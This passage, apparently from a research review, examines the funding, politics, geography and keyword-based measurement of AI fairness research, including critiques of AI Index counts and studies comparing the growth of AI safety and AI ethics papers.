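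That argument supports giving researchers access, though, which doesn't have to come with funding. A regulator could require a company to open its systems to researchers paid by someone else, much as bank examiners inspect lending models without depending on the bank's goodwill. Without such a rule, a researcher who annoys a company may lose access as well as funding.

People in the field are divided about industry's role. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Respondents worried about the FAccT conference's close connections with industry and wanted more openness about them. They also wanted researchers to work closely with practitioners, many of whom work in industry.

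The case for a conflict of interest is therefore strong, but the size of its effect on fairness research is unknown. According to *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026), earlier studies of conference sponsorship dealt mainly with medicine and public health, and most were qualitative or looked at only a few sponsors. A better test would compare the questions chosen by company-funded and independent researchers with similar training and interests.

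### US policy since 2025

The US government pays for much academic research and writes voluntary standards that companies follow. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had directed agencies to address algorithmic discrimination. In another order, Trump told agencies to end "equity-related" grants.

The NSF announced in April 2025 that it was terminating awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring. In June a federal judge ordered several agencies, including the NSF, to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

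The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing the risks of AI, which lists fairness among the features of a trustworthy system. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had dropped AI fairness from its new agreement with outside research partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In July the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from the framework.

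An executive order issued on the same day as the Action Plan required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This changes what the government means by bias. Fairness researchers usually ask whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people, while the order is mainly about whether a model's answers favour a political view.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but 33% of organisations in the survey that Stanford HAI reports said it influenced their decisions on responsible AI. Companies that adopted the framework to satisfy customers have more reason to keep their fairness checks, whatever a new version says, than those that followed it to please the government.

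These documents show that the government cancelled grants and changed its instructions, but not how much research on AI fairness stopped. The NSF's announcement did not mention algorithmic fairness, and a project's wording may have mattered a lot. A project on "error rates in credit scoring" might have survived while one on "equity in lending algorithms" was cancelled, even if both planned the same analysis. Researchers who expect this have a reason to change their vocabulary, which would make keyword searches undercount research on the subject.

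Grawert (2026) warns in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* that funding cuts and attacks on the independence of agencies could set American technology, health care and the economy back by decades. This prediction concerns American science as a whole, and it is too early to tell whether it is right.

FAccT received a record number of submissions in January 2026, which shows no sudden collapse. But the record is weak evidence about the cuts, because the total includes authors from every country and research takes time. A grant cancelled in 2025 might otherwise have paid a doctoral student until 2028, so most of the lost papers would not have been submitted by January 2026 anyway.

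### Who writes the papers

Shrestha and colleagues searched five databases and FAccT's proceedings for papers on AI bias, almost all from 2015 or later. Of the 692 papers they kept, 389 had at least one author in the United States and 337, or 48.7%, had a first author there. In computing, the first author has usually done most of the work, so the second figure is a rough measure of who leads the research.

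American researchers dominate most in what the study calls general fairness, which covers definitions and methods that aren't tied to one use. They were first authors of 58.3% of those papers, compared with 8.8% for the UK and 1.3% for China. Research on health is more evenly spread, with 45.2% of first authors from the United States, 7.0% from Canada and 6.1% from the UK.

When the study counts all authors, Google has the largest share of general fairness research, at 18.6%. Among first authors, its share falls to 9.6%, behind Carnegie Mellon University (15.8%) and Cornell (10.5%). These percentages seem to be shares among the leading institutions only, not of all fairness papers. The drop suggests that Google's staff join many projects that university researchers lead.

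That pattern could mean that Google's researchers are simply useful colleagues who bring data and computing power, or that their involvement makes university researchers more cautious. A list of authors is not enough to tell which.

Part of the American lead also comes from the databases the study used, which mostly cover English-language publications from richer countries. A Brazilian law journal in Portuguese, for example, would probably not appear. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that wider coverage would reverse the result.

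The team is most concerned about general fairness research because researchers elsewhere take their definitions and tests from it. Some of the team work in Nepal, where they found that language models show bias in forms that tests from other countries don't fully capture. Their count of authors shows that few people outside a handful of countries are in a position to find out whether American methods work badly abroad, though they admit it doesn't prove that the methods do.

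The researchers resemble each other in politics as well as nationality. In Laufer and colleagues' survey, 54 people described their political views. About two-thirds chose "liberal", many of the rest wrote in something else, most often "socialist", and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The survey received 60 replies to 918 emails, so it may have missed people who felt out of place. Still, it suggests that few people at FAccT would defend the libertarian view that a bank can lend to whomever it likes without wronging anybody.

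### Did China overtake the United States?

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports a remarkable reversal in research on responsible AI at six leading conferences. From 2024 to 2025, papers with American authors fell from 788 to 394, while papers with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. The year before, however, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) had given different country figures for 2024:

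| | United States | China | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as first published | 669 | 268 | 1,278 |
| 2024, as published a year later | 788 | 322 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 394 | 812 | 1,521 |

The total for 2024 stayed the same, but both countries' figures rose by almost a fifth. Stanford HAI must therefore have changed how it assigns papers to countries or where it gets that information, and neither edition explains its method.

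Many papers still count for more than one country in 2025, since the counts for the ten leading countries alone add up to 1,811 for 1,521 papers. The count therefore has not switched to only the first author's country, which would have lowered the American figure because Americans also co-author many papers that people elsewhere lead. The equivalent sum for 2024, as first published, was 1,333 for 1,278 papers. If anything, the newer figures credit more countries per paper, which should have raised the American number.

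The AI Index also changed how it selects papers. Both editions used keyword searches, but human reviewers checked every match for the earlier one. For the later one, according to Stanford HAI, people checked only matches for the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and the rest were classified by a language model. The new method could have let in more papers of a kind that Chinese researchers often write. But it could explain the fall in American papers only if it also excluded hundreds that human reviewers would have accepted, in a year when the total rose by 19%.

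China's lead is therefore probably real. Even compared with the lower figures for 2024, China's count tripled and the American count fell by 41%. The American share was already shrinking before 2025, from about 79% of the papers from 2019 to 2023 to 52% in 2024, by the earlier edition's figures. Such a large fall in a single year is harder to believe, and missing or differently recorded affiliations could account for some of it. Stanford HAI could settle the matter by recounting both years with one method and publishing the list of papers.

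The cuts to American research funding are an unlikely explanation. Authors submitted papers for the 2025 meetings of AAAI and ICLR in the summer and autumn of 2024, before Trump took office, and submitted those for ICML and FAccT in January 2025, before the NSF cancelled any of these grants.

The figures also don't show that China leads in fairness research. They cover responsible AI as a whole, which includes privacy, transparency, and security and safety (now the largest part), and the AI Index doesn't break down the country figures by subject. Shrestha and colleagues found very few Chinese papers on general fairness but many more on language models and recommender systems. Their collection spans more than a decade, so it could miss a recent change.

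### Whom the research studies

The people researchers study come from an even narrower range of countries. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined all 416 papers from FAccT's first five years and kept the 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. Of these, 108 (84%) used data only from Western countries, and 63% only from the United States.

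The 84% leaves out 288 FAccT papers that used no data about people, didn't say where their data came from, or were abstracts or tutorials. "Western" is a cultural category here, so Japan and South Korea count as non-Western although both are rich democracies.

Western data was less dominant at two related conferences. The figure was 76% at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. It was 37% at ICWSM, a conference on social media, according to a later study by members of the same team, cited in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026).

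FAccT's high figure is largely due to the reuse of old datasets. Of the 128 papers, 90 used only data that others had collected. The Adult dataset, which contains American census records, appeared in 23 papers, ProPublica's COMPAS data from Florida in 21, and a set of 1,000 German credit records in 13. Shared datasets helped make fairness a research agenda, but they also concentrated the research on a few places.

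Collecting new data may reduce the reliance on Western participants a little. Papers whose authors ran their own interviews or surveys had slightly less Western samples, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. Papers with authors from several countries were also less likely to study only Western people. But three-quarters of the 128 papers had authors from a single country, and collecting data abroad costs much more than downloading an existing dataset.

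The source of the data matters because a dataset limits which kinds of unfairness a researcher can look for. American records usually include race and sex but have no column for caste. An Indian bank might pass every test that researchers had developed on those records and still refuse good borrowers because of their caste.

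## How many AI papers take up these subjects?

Six leading AI conferences accepted 1,521 papers on responsible AI in 2025, according to the AI Index. Of these, 462 dealt with fairness and bias, which is roughly 3% of all the papers the conferences accepted on any subject. The AI Index has no matching figure for accountability or justice. It counts papers by keyword search, so its results depend heavily on which words the researchers chose.

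### A search of 110,108 titles

For *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb searched for words related to ethics in the titles of 59,352 papers from six conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, and 50,756 papers from computing journals. The papers date from the early 1980s to 2017, the year before FAccT and AIES first met.

They based their keywords on published discussions of AI's ethical problems and on the topics of the first AIES conference. Grouped by subject, the 28 keywords were:

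- ethics in general: ethics, ethical, ethic, morality, moral, humanity, humane;
- law and responsibility: law, rights, responsibility, accountability, accountable;
- prejudice: racism, racist, machine bias;
- work and society: workforce, employment, unemployment, society, sustainability;
- privacy and security: privacy, security, secure;
- deception: fool, fooled, fooling;
- machine minds: sentience, sentient.

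A longer list of keywords had produced too many irrelevant matches. In robotics, for example, "control" usually refers to control systems, and "social" mostly appeared in "social networks". Prates and colleagues dropped such words, then manually removed any remaining papers that used a keyword in a sense unrelated to ethics.

Prates and colleagues reported the average number of matches per title, so 0.01 means one match for every 100 titles. Over five-year periods, the conferences never got much above 0.012, while computing journals reached 0.08. Adding up the yearly conference figures gives about 170 matches in 59,352 papers, or one for every 350. There were 24 matches in 2017, including 17 at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and three each at NeurIPS and ICML. They concluded that AI researchers paid little attention to ethics.

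The list of search terms includes "fool", "security" and "law" but omits "fairness", "discrimination" and "justice". Apart from "racism" and "racist", its only term for biased decisions is "machine bias", the title of ProPublica's article about COMPAS. Prates and colleagues name fairness, accountability and justice in their conclusion as issues that AI raises, but of the three they searched only for accountability.

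Several papers that shaped the field have none of the keywords in their titles, including *Discrimination-aware data mining*, *Fairness Through Awareness* and *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which introduced two of the best-known fairness criteria at NeurIPS in 2016, has none either. But its title does contain "learning" and "supervised learning", which were on the lists of classical AI topics and fashionable topics that Prates and colleagues used for comparison. Counting it would therefore have made the gap between ethics and the rest of AI look wider.

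The search term "fool" can match a paper about images that trick a classifier, and "security" can match one about protecting a computer network. The manual check could improve precision by removing such papers if the reviewers thought they had nothing to do with ethics, but it couldn't improve recall, because it couldn't add papers that the search had missed.

The comparison with other topics also relies on some very broad keywords. The classical list includes "learning" and "robot", and the fashionable one includes "neural". These words appear in so many titles at machine-learning and robotics conferences that they would outnumber ethics keywords even if researchers cared a great deal about ethics.

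The yearly results also fluctuate because the numbers are small. Matches at AAAI quadrupled between 2015 and 2016, but only from 3 to 12. ICML's highest yearly figure, 0.023 in 1994, comes from a single match.

Prates and colleagues recognised that their search left out workshops, where researchers also discussed ethics. The omission matters because fairness researchers had been meeting at workshops since 2014. Prates and colleagues argued that ethics was still missing from the main tracks of the big conferences, where it would reach most AI researchers.

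They were probably right on that narrower point. The three matches at NeurIPS in 2017 were about 0.4% of its papers, so even ten times as many would have been only about 4%. But the search can't show how much research on fairness there was, or how quickly it was growing. Hort and colleagues later found 20 papers from 2017 just on reducing bias in classifiers, although they searched many more venues.

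The journal figures are even less reliable. Prates and colleagues combined several journals on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems, all published by the IEEE, an engineering society. Their yearly table gives this group 0.32 matches per title in 1992 and at least 0.05 in every year. Over all years, the group has about 1,400 matches in 10,731 papers, far more matches than the six conferences combined. These numbers don't fit the peak of 0.08 reported in the paper's text, and it is hard to believe that a third of such papers dealt with ethics in 1992. The column may show matches for a different list, or the manual check may have missed many uses of "law" in its engineering sense.

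### What titles leave out

A paper can deal with ethics without mentioning it in the title. Prates and colleagues checked whether titles gave a misleading picture by comparing them with abstracts, which they had for some of the papers. When an ethics keyword appeared in an abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.53% of the time, compared with 8.71% for the classical and fashionable keywords.

Suppose a conference's titles contain 500 matches for ordinary AI topics and 10 for ethics, a ratio of 50 to 1. Dividing each number by its rate estimates how many matches the abstracts would contain:

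- ordinary topics: 500 ÷ 0.0871 ≈ 5,741;
- ethics: 10 ÷ 0.1153 ≈ 87.

The ratio is now about 66 to 1, so ethics looks more common, relative to other topics, in titles than it would in abstracts. This supports the claim that ethics received relatively little attention, at least for the ethics words on the list. The ratio doesn't cover words missing from the list, such as "fairness".

The same calculation suggests that most papers that use these words don't have them in their titles. For every ten papers with a matching title, about 87 have a matching abstract, although some of those may mention privacy or the law only in passing.

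Another result in the study seems to contradict this. When Prates and colleagues searched abstracts, they found "almost no noticeable differences" in how often ethics keywords appeared, with peaks of about 0.01 at AAAI and 0.004 at NeurIPS, close to the figures for titles. If only 11.53% of the matches in abstracts also appear in titles, the figures for abstracts should be nearly nine times as high. Both results can be correct only if Prates and colleagues calculated them in different ways, and they don't explain whether they did. So even for the listed keywords, the amount of attention is uncertain by almost a factor of ten.

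### How the AI Index used the list

The *2021 AI Index Report* repeated the search. Prates, Avelar and Lamb prepared the data themselves, using the same 28 keywords. They now counted papers with at least one match, so a title containing both "ethical" and "responsibility" counted once instead of twice. This is a better measure because it gives a share of papers. But the list still didn't include "fairness", although FAccT had already met three times.

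Other parts of the *2021 AI Index Report* used different keywords. The search for news stories about AI ethics included "fairness", "discrimination" and "accountability", and the list used to find university courses on the subject included "fairness" and "equality". A news story about fairness in AI could therefore count as ethics even though a research paper with "fairness" in its title did not count unless it also used one of the 28 keywords.

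### Six conferences from 2019 to 2025

The AI Index later replaced this search with one for responsible AI. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025), a chapter of the 2025 edition, reports the results for AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, divided into four subtopics. Stanford HAI added another year of results in the 2026 edition, published on 13 April (AIhub, *2026 AI Index Report released*, 2026).

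| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 124 | 150 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Security and safety | 162 | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Sum of the four | 347 | 524 | 704 | 777 | 1,094 | 1,470 | 1,756 |
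| All responsible AI papers | 329 | 489 | 644 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

This series is not a continuation of the older one. Prates and colleagues found 24 matches at their six conferences in 2017, and the AI Index found 329 papers at its six in 2019. Much of the difference arises because the AI Index counted new subjects, such as explainability, and replaced the robotics conferences with others, including FAccT and AIES.

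In 2025, between 7.6% and 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences were about responsible AI. Those conferences must have accepted around 16,000 papers, so the 462 fairness papers were roughly 3% of the total. The six conferences do not include ACL or the other main conferences on language processing, so the figures omit much of the research on bias in language models. Reuel makes a similar point about privacy, which has its own specialist conferences.

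Stanford HAI describes the share at the general conferences as flat since 2019, apart from a recent fall at AAAI. The figures it has published are less steady than that:

| Responsible AI papers as a share of all papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 13.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| ICML | 3.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ICLR | – | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| AAAI | – | 13.4% | 8.0% |

From 2023 to 2024, the share fell by about a third at NeurIPS and more than doubled at ICML. Many of the same people submit to both conferences, so their interests are unlikely to have changed so much in opposite directions. Some of the change probably comes from how the AI Index found or classified the papers.

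The subtopic counts have similar jumps. Papers on privacy fell from 150 to 92 in 2022 and then rose to 213. In 2024, fairness and security both nearly doubled while privacy and transparency both fell. Reuel takes the rise in fairness papers, from 212 to 408, as a sign of growing academic interest, and some of the rise surely does reflect that. But people assigned each paper to subtopics, and a change in how they did so could produce the same pattern.

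Both editions give the same figures for 2019 to 2024, but the AI Index changed its method for 2025 and had a language model classify many of the matches. The new method could therefore account for all of the 13% rise in 2025, from 408 to 462. The longer trend is more secure, because fairness papers increased eightfold from 2019 to 2025 and only a very large error could account for all of that growth.

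### The words behind the fairness count

The 2025 edition prints its keywords. For fairness and bias there were 16:

- phrases that contain "fairness": group fairness, individual fairness, algorithmic fairness, representational fairness, fairness and bias;
- related words: unfair, unfairness, fair ML, fair data practices;
- bias and discrimination: discrimination, nondiscrimination, bias mitigation, bias detection;
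- wider terms: justice, equity in AI, ethical algorithm design.

This list is much better than the one from 2018, but it oddly omits the word "fairness" while including several phrases that contain it. If the search followed the list exactly, it would miss a paper on "fairness constraints" or "fair classification" unless the paper also used one of the listed terms. The list also omits "demographic parity" and "equalised odds", although many technical papers on fairness name one of them. How much these omissions matter depends on whether the AI Index searched titles, abstracts or whole papers, which the appendix doesn't specify. Almost any full paper on fairness will use "discrimination" or "unfair" somewhere, but a title often won't.

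The list includes the word "justice", so research on justice counts towards fairness and bias. A paper about who profits from data labelling in Kenya could, if it used the word, be counted with one about equalising error rates. The total of 462 papers therefore doesn't show how many were about justice in the wider sense. It may also leave out papers about power or exploitation that don't use the word.

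Accountability has no subtopic or keyword of its own. Stanford HAI lists "accountability and liability" among the dimensions of responsible AI, defining it as a clear assignment of responsibility for what a system does, so that someone can investigate harms and put them right, but it counts papers only in the four subtopics. Some research on accountability is still counted because it mentions audits. "Audit" and "auditing" are keywords for transparency and explainability, while "audits" is a keyword for security. A study of New York's hiring audits might therefore be counted under transparency, security or both. A legal study of who should pay when a lending model fails might not be counted at all.

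Some keywords for the other subtopics are very broad. Those for transparency include "causality", and those for security include "attacks" and "fraud detection". The search could therefore match a paper on detecting stolen credit cards that might have nothing to do with whether the bank treats its customers responsibly. For the 2025 edition, people checked every match, which should have removed many such papers. But as with the 2018 search, the check couldn't recover relevant papers that used none of the keywords.

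### Papers that count twice

The 2025 counts for the four subtopics add up to 1,756, but there were only 1,521 separate papers because some fall under more than one subtopic. For example, a paper on fair lending and borrowers' privacy counts under both fairness and privacy, but only once in the total.

The 235 extra entries could come from anywhere between 79 and 235 papers, because a paper listed under two subtopics adds one extra entry and a paper listed under all four adds three.

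Of the separate papers on responsible AI, 462 (30%) deal with fairness, some of them alongside other subtopics. Fairness makes up only 26% of the subtopic labels, because a paper with two labels counts twice in the total number of labels.

The overlap between subtopics has also grown. The subtopic counts added up to 5% more than the number of papers in 2019 and 15% more in 2025. Adding them together would exaggerate growth, showing a fivefold increase when the number of separate papers grew 4.6-fold. Researchers may be combining subjects more often, or the people and software classifying the papers may have become more likely to assign a second label.

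### Correcting for missed papers and wrong matches

Almost all FAccT papers should be about responsible AI in some sense, so the conference is a useful test of the AI Index's search. In 2025, the AI Index counted only 147 of the 218 papers FAccT accepted (67.43%). At AIES it counted 54.68%.

If all 218 FAccT papers were relevant, the search had a recall of about 67% there. But some of the 71 papers it missed may fall outside the four subtopics, such as a study of who is liable for a faulty product. If 20 of them do, the search found 147 of the remaining 198, a recall of 74%. Those 20 would still count as missed for someone who wants to count all research on fairness, accountability and justice. AIES is a weaker test because it covers an even wider range of subjects, including some that may not belong under responsible AI.

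The formula for correcting a number of papers also works for a share:

true share = observed share × precision ÷ recall

At NeurIPS, the AI Index found that 7.98% of papers were about responsible AI, or 422 of the 5,290 that the main track accepted. The AI Index publishes neither the precision nor the recall of its search, so the best one can do is try some plausible values:

| Assumption | Precision | Recall | Corrected share | Papers |
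|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every match is right, and recall is the same as at FAccT | 100% | 67% | 11.8% | 626 |
| Most matches are right, but the search misses half the relevant papers | 90% | 50% | 14.4% | 760 |
| One match in five is wrong, but the search misses few papers | 80% | 90% | 7.1% | 375 |

The highest result is twice the lowest. The familiar 8% figure is close to the bottom of this range. It would be exactly right only if precision and recall were equal, meaning there were as many wrong matches as missed papers.

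Recall could easily differ between FAccT and NeurIPS, so the first row isn't necessarily the best choice, even though it uses a figure from a real conference. FAccT attracts lawyers and social scientists, who may write about "power", "harm" or "participation", none of which is among the fairness keywords in the 2025 edition. NeurIPS papers more often use standard technical terms, and "differential privacy", "interpretability" and "adversarial attack" are all in that edition's lists, which would make recall higher at NeurIPS. For fairness alone, recall could be lower there, because technical papers often name a specific criterion that isn't on the list.

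Precision is even harder to carry over. Almost all FAccT papers are relevant, so a search there could have near-perfect precision. At NeurIPS, most papers have nothing to do with responsible AI, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong matches. Suppose 10% of the 5,290 papers (529) are relevant, and the search wrongly includes 2% of the other 4,761, or 95 papers. Only 327 of the 422 papers the AI Index counted would then be relevant, so precision would be 77% and recall 62%.

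One could estimate how many relevant papers the AI Index missed by reading a random sample of those it didn't count. NeurIPS had 4,868 of these in 2025. If 20 papers in a sample of 500 (4%) were relevant, the search would have missed about 195 papers, and the true number would probably lie between about 110 and 280. That range is wide, but the estimate would be much better than one based on a rate borrowed from another conference.

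These errors matter less for trends if they stay constant. A search that misses a third of the relevant papers every year still measures their growth correctly. But the vocabulary of AI research changes quickly, and the 2025 edition's lists include fairly recent terms such as "machine unlearning" and "red teaming". A search using these lists may find a larger share of recent papers than of papers from 2019, which would exaggerate growth.

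The opposite could happen if researchers adopt new terms faster than the AI Index adds them. Suppose every match is right, but recall falls from 80% to 60% over several years. If the observed share stayed at 8%, the AI Index would report no change even though the true share had risen by a third, from 10% to about 13%.

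## Has research on AI safety displaced research on fairness and ethics?

Research on AI ethics has grown. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied published almost four times as many ethics papers in 2025 as in 2020. But research on AI safety grew much faster and overtook it in 2025. Safety researchers try to stop highly capable systems from causing catastrophes, either through misuse or by pursuing goals that people didn't intend.

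The claim that safety has displaced ethics can mean that there are fewer ethics papers, that ethics has a smaller share of all papers, or that the public and funders give it less attention. Counting papers can test the first two, but it doesn't measure funding or news coverage for the subject.

### Counting both fields with one method

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has come to dominate the field while ignoring harm to Black people. They stated in advance which results would contradict them. They also fixed their definitions before counting, and a language model then put each paper into one of four classes:

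- **AI ethics:** harms that AI systems cause to people and groups.
- **AI safety:** aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.
- **Reliability and explainability:** whether more limited models are dependable and people can understand their decisions.
- **General machine learning:** everything else.

The model also received rules for borderline cases. A paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, for example by testing a chatbot's guardrails. Papers on methods that protect people's data during training count as ethics, but papers on attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety. Research on how models work internally counts as safety, even if it uses toy models.

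Of the 69,290 papers, 76.5% came from machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from language-processing conferences and 2.5% from the three conferences that specialise in ethics. The first stage of filtering kept 8,374 papers on ethics or safety. The second stage removed those that treated the subject only as a side issue, which were 19% of the ethics papers and 31% of the safety papers. That left 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

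The second model that checked samples agreed with 98% of the first-stage decisions, but with only 85% of the decisions about side notes. Even 85% is less impressive than it looks, because most papers pass the second stage and two careless models would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

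The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, which is only moderate. Kappa for the first stage was 0.89.

One of the researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's main model in 96 of 131 judgments. In the first stage, that model was right in only 12 of 30 disputed cases, but all 18 of its mistakes were irrelevant papers that it had kept, which the second stage could still remove. Nobody checked the papers where both models agreed. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size couldn't produce the growth in safety research.

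### More papers and a steady share

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Both together | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) |

Most of the growth in safety research came late, with 160 papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. Ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of all papers throughout. If ethics had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 920 papers in 2025 instead of 1,213. Safety and ethics both gained share between 2020 and 2025, while the rest of machine learning fell from 95% of papers to 88%.

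Ethics receives less attention at the mainstream venues, the large general conferences on machine learning and language processing. In 2025 these published 1,255 safety papers (6.4%) and 836 ethics papers (4.2%). Silva and Oduro describe the ethics share there as having fallen to 4.2%, but any fall must have been from a peak between 2020 and 2025, because the 2020 share was lower. FAccT and AIES published 138 papers in 2020. If 100 of those were about ethics, the mainstream venues published the other 218 of that year's 318 ethics papers, which was 3.2% of their total.

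The share of ethics papers published at the field's three specialist conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, so ethics researchers did not retreat to them. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at these conferences.

Some ethics research may now be labelled safety research. For example, someone who once wrote about offensive output might now present the same work as a test of a chatbot's guardrails. But only 246 of the safety papers (11%) mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and some of these may not be relabelled ethics research.

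### What counts as safety

Other researchers define safety much more broadly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, although their data did not yet include NeurIPS or ICML for 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. They needed the second step because, in a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers on other subjects.

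| | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety or ethics | 6,408 | 6,442 |
| Safety | 2,182 | 2,874 |
| Ethics | 4,226 | 2,959 |
| Mixed | No such class | 609 |
| Robustness of ordinary models | Reliability | Safety |
| Main question | What does each field study? | Who works with whom? |

The two studies found almost the same number of papers in total, but Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, while Roytburg and Miller counted about equal numbers of each.

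Silva and Oduro mostly agree with Roytburg and Miller about which papers are on ethics, but not about which are on safety. They matched 4,317 papers in Roytburg and Miller's study to papers in their own. They classified 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics the same way. But they classified only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. For example, a paper on helping an image classifier cope with blurred photographs could be classified as safety in one study and reliability in the other.

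Under the narrow definition, safety is a tiny field that grew very quickly and only just passed ethics, while under a broad one it was already large. In the AI Index's keyword counts, "security and safety" had almost three times as many papers as fairness in 2019 but only 1.4 times as many in 2025, so fairness was catching up. Both definitions are reasonable. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow one because it matches the risks that AI companies' safety policies cover. That makes it more useful to anyone worried about the influence of those policies, but it is a poor measure of how much research there is on making AI dependable.

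### Two groups that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how separate the two groups of researchers are. They drew a co-author network of the 4,564 people who had at least two papers in their collection, and calculated its homophily, the share of links that stay within one field:

homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) ÷ all links

Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined two researchers in the same field. The separate figures for each field imply that, of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen their co-authors regardless of field, only about 51% of the links would have been within the same field.

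The method produces some of this gap, because the papers that link authors also determine their labels. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by how many of its matching keywords came from the safety list, then combined each author's paper scores into a label. Two people who always write together therefore get the same label. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have shared a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. So every link between the fields must involve an author with a mixed record, and such authors make up 51% of the network.

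Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. This largely avoids the problem, because each paper's label depends only on its own words. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%, and slightly more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it.

A few authors link the two groups. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, and 88% through the best-connected 5%. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, homophily, the tendency to co-author within one's own group, rose to 90.7%.

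They see this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But most co-author networks depend on a few prolific people, and when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 53% of the chains. Ethics researchers aren't especially close to each other either. Chains of up to five links connected 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field.

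Researchers in the two fields also tend to ignore each other's ideas. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that 95.4% of papers don't engage with the other field. Open hostility is rare, though more common in ethics papers. The study classes 5.5% of the ethics papers that refer to safety as radical confrontation, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics.

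### Fairness in research on language models

Much recent safety research concerns language models, so displacement might be easier to see in research on them. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 14,648 papers on the limitations of these models, published between January 2022 and March 2025. It used a language model to assign the papers to topics, then tracked each topic's share over time.

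On arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, the share of these papers on bias and fairness fell from a peak of nearly 25% to about 13%, a statistically significant decline. At peer-reviewed venues, mainly ACL and its sister conferences, the share fell from about 17% in the spring of 2023 to 10% at the end of 2024. That decline was not statistically significant, but there were fewer papers and the quarterly figures fluctuated a lot, so a real decline can't be ruled out.

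In the arXiv results, fairness was one of several older topics that lost ground to newer ones. The share of papers on the difficulty of aligning models with human values rose to about 18%, and papers on security also gained, which is consistent with safety research displacing fairness research. But models that combine text and images also took up a growing share, and the share of papers on generalisation, a model's ability to handle unfamiliar material, fell even further than that of fairness, from about 35% to 20%. Concern about AI catastrophe is unlikely to explain the fall in generalisation.

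Here too, a topic's share can shrink while the amount of research on it grows. Research on limitations grew about 28-fold on arXiv, so a topic whose share halved would still have grown about 14-fold. The result also depends on how one sorts the papers. When Kostikova and colleagues used a different method that put each paper in at most one topic, social bias was the largest topic on arXiv over the whole period, with 16.8% of papers.

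The best evidence that fairness research has stopped growing comes from TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 papers from the workshop's first six years. The workshop had six fairness papers in both 2023 and 2026, but its total grew from 28 papers to 41, so the share on fairness fell from 21% to 15%. Over the same period, the number of papers on machine ethics and safety rose from three to nine.

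Safety wasn't the main reason for the workshop's growth, however. Papers on truthfulness, such as whether a model invents facts, rose from 6 to 13, and papers on explainability from 2 to 13. The numbers are also small, and people and models agreed less on which papers were about safety (a kappa of 0.53) than on which were about fairness (0.89). Gupta and colleagues think topics mostly follow new capabilities. For example, after companies released powerful chatbots in late 2022, researchers had many more invented facts and successful attacks to study.

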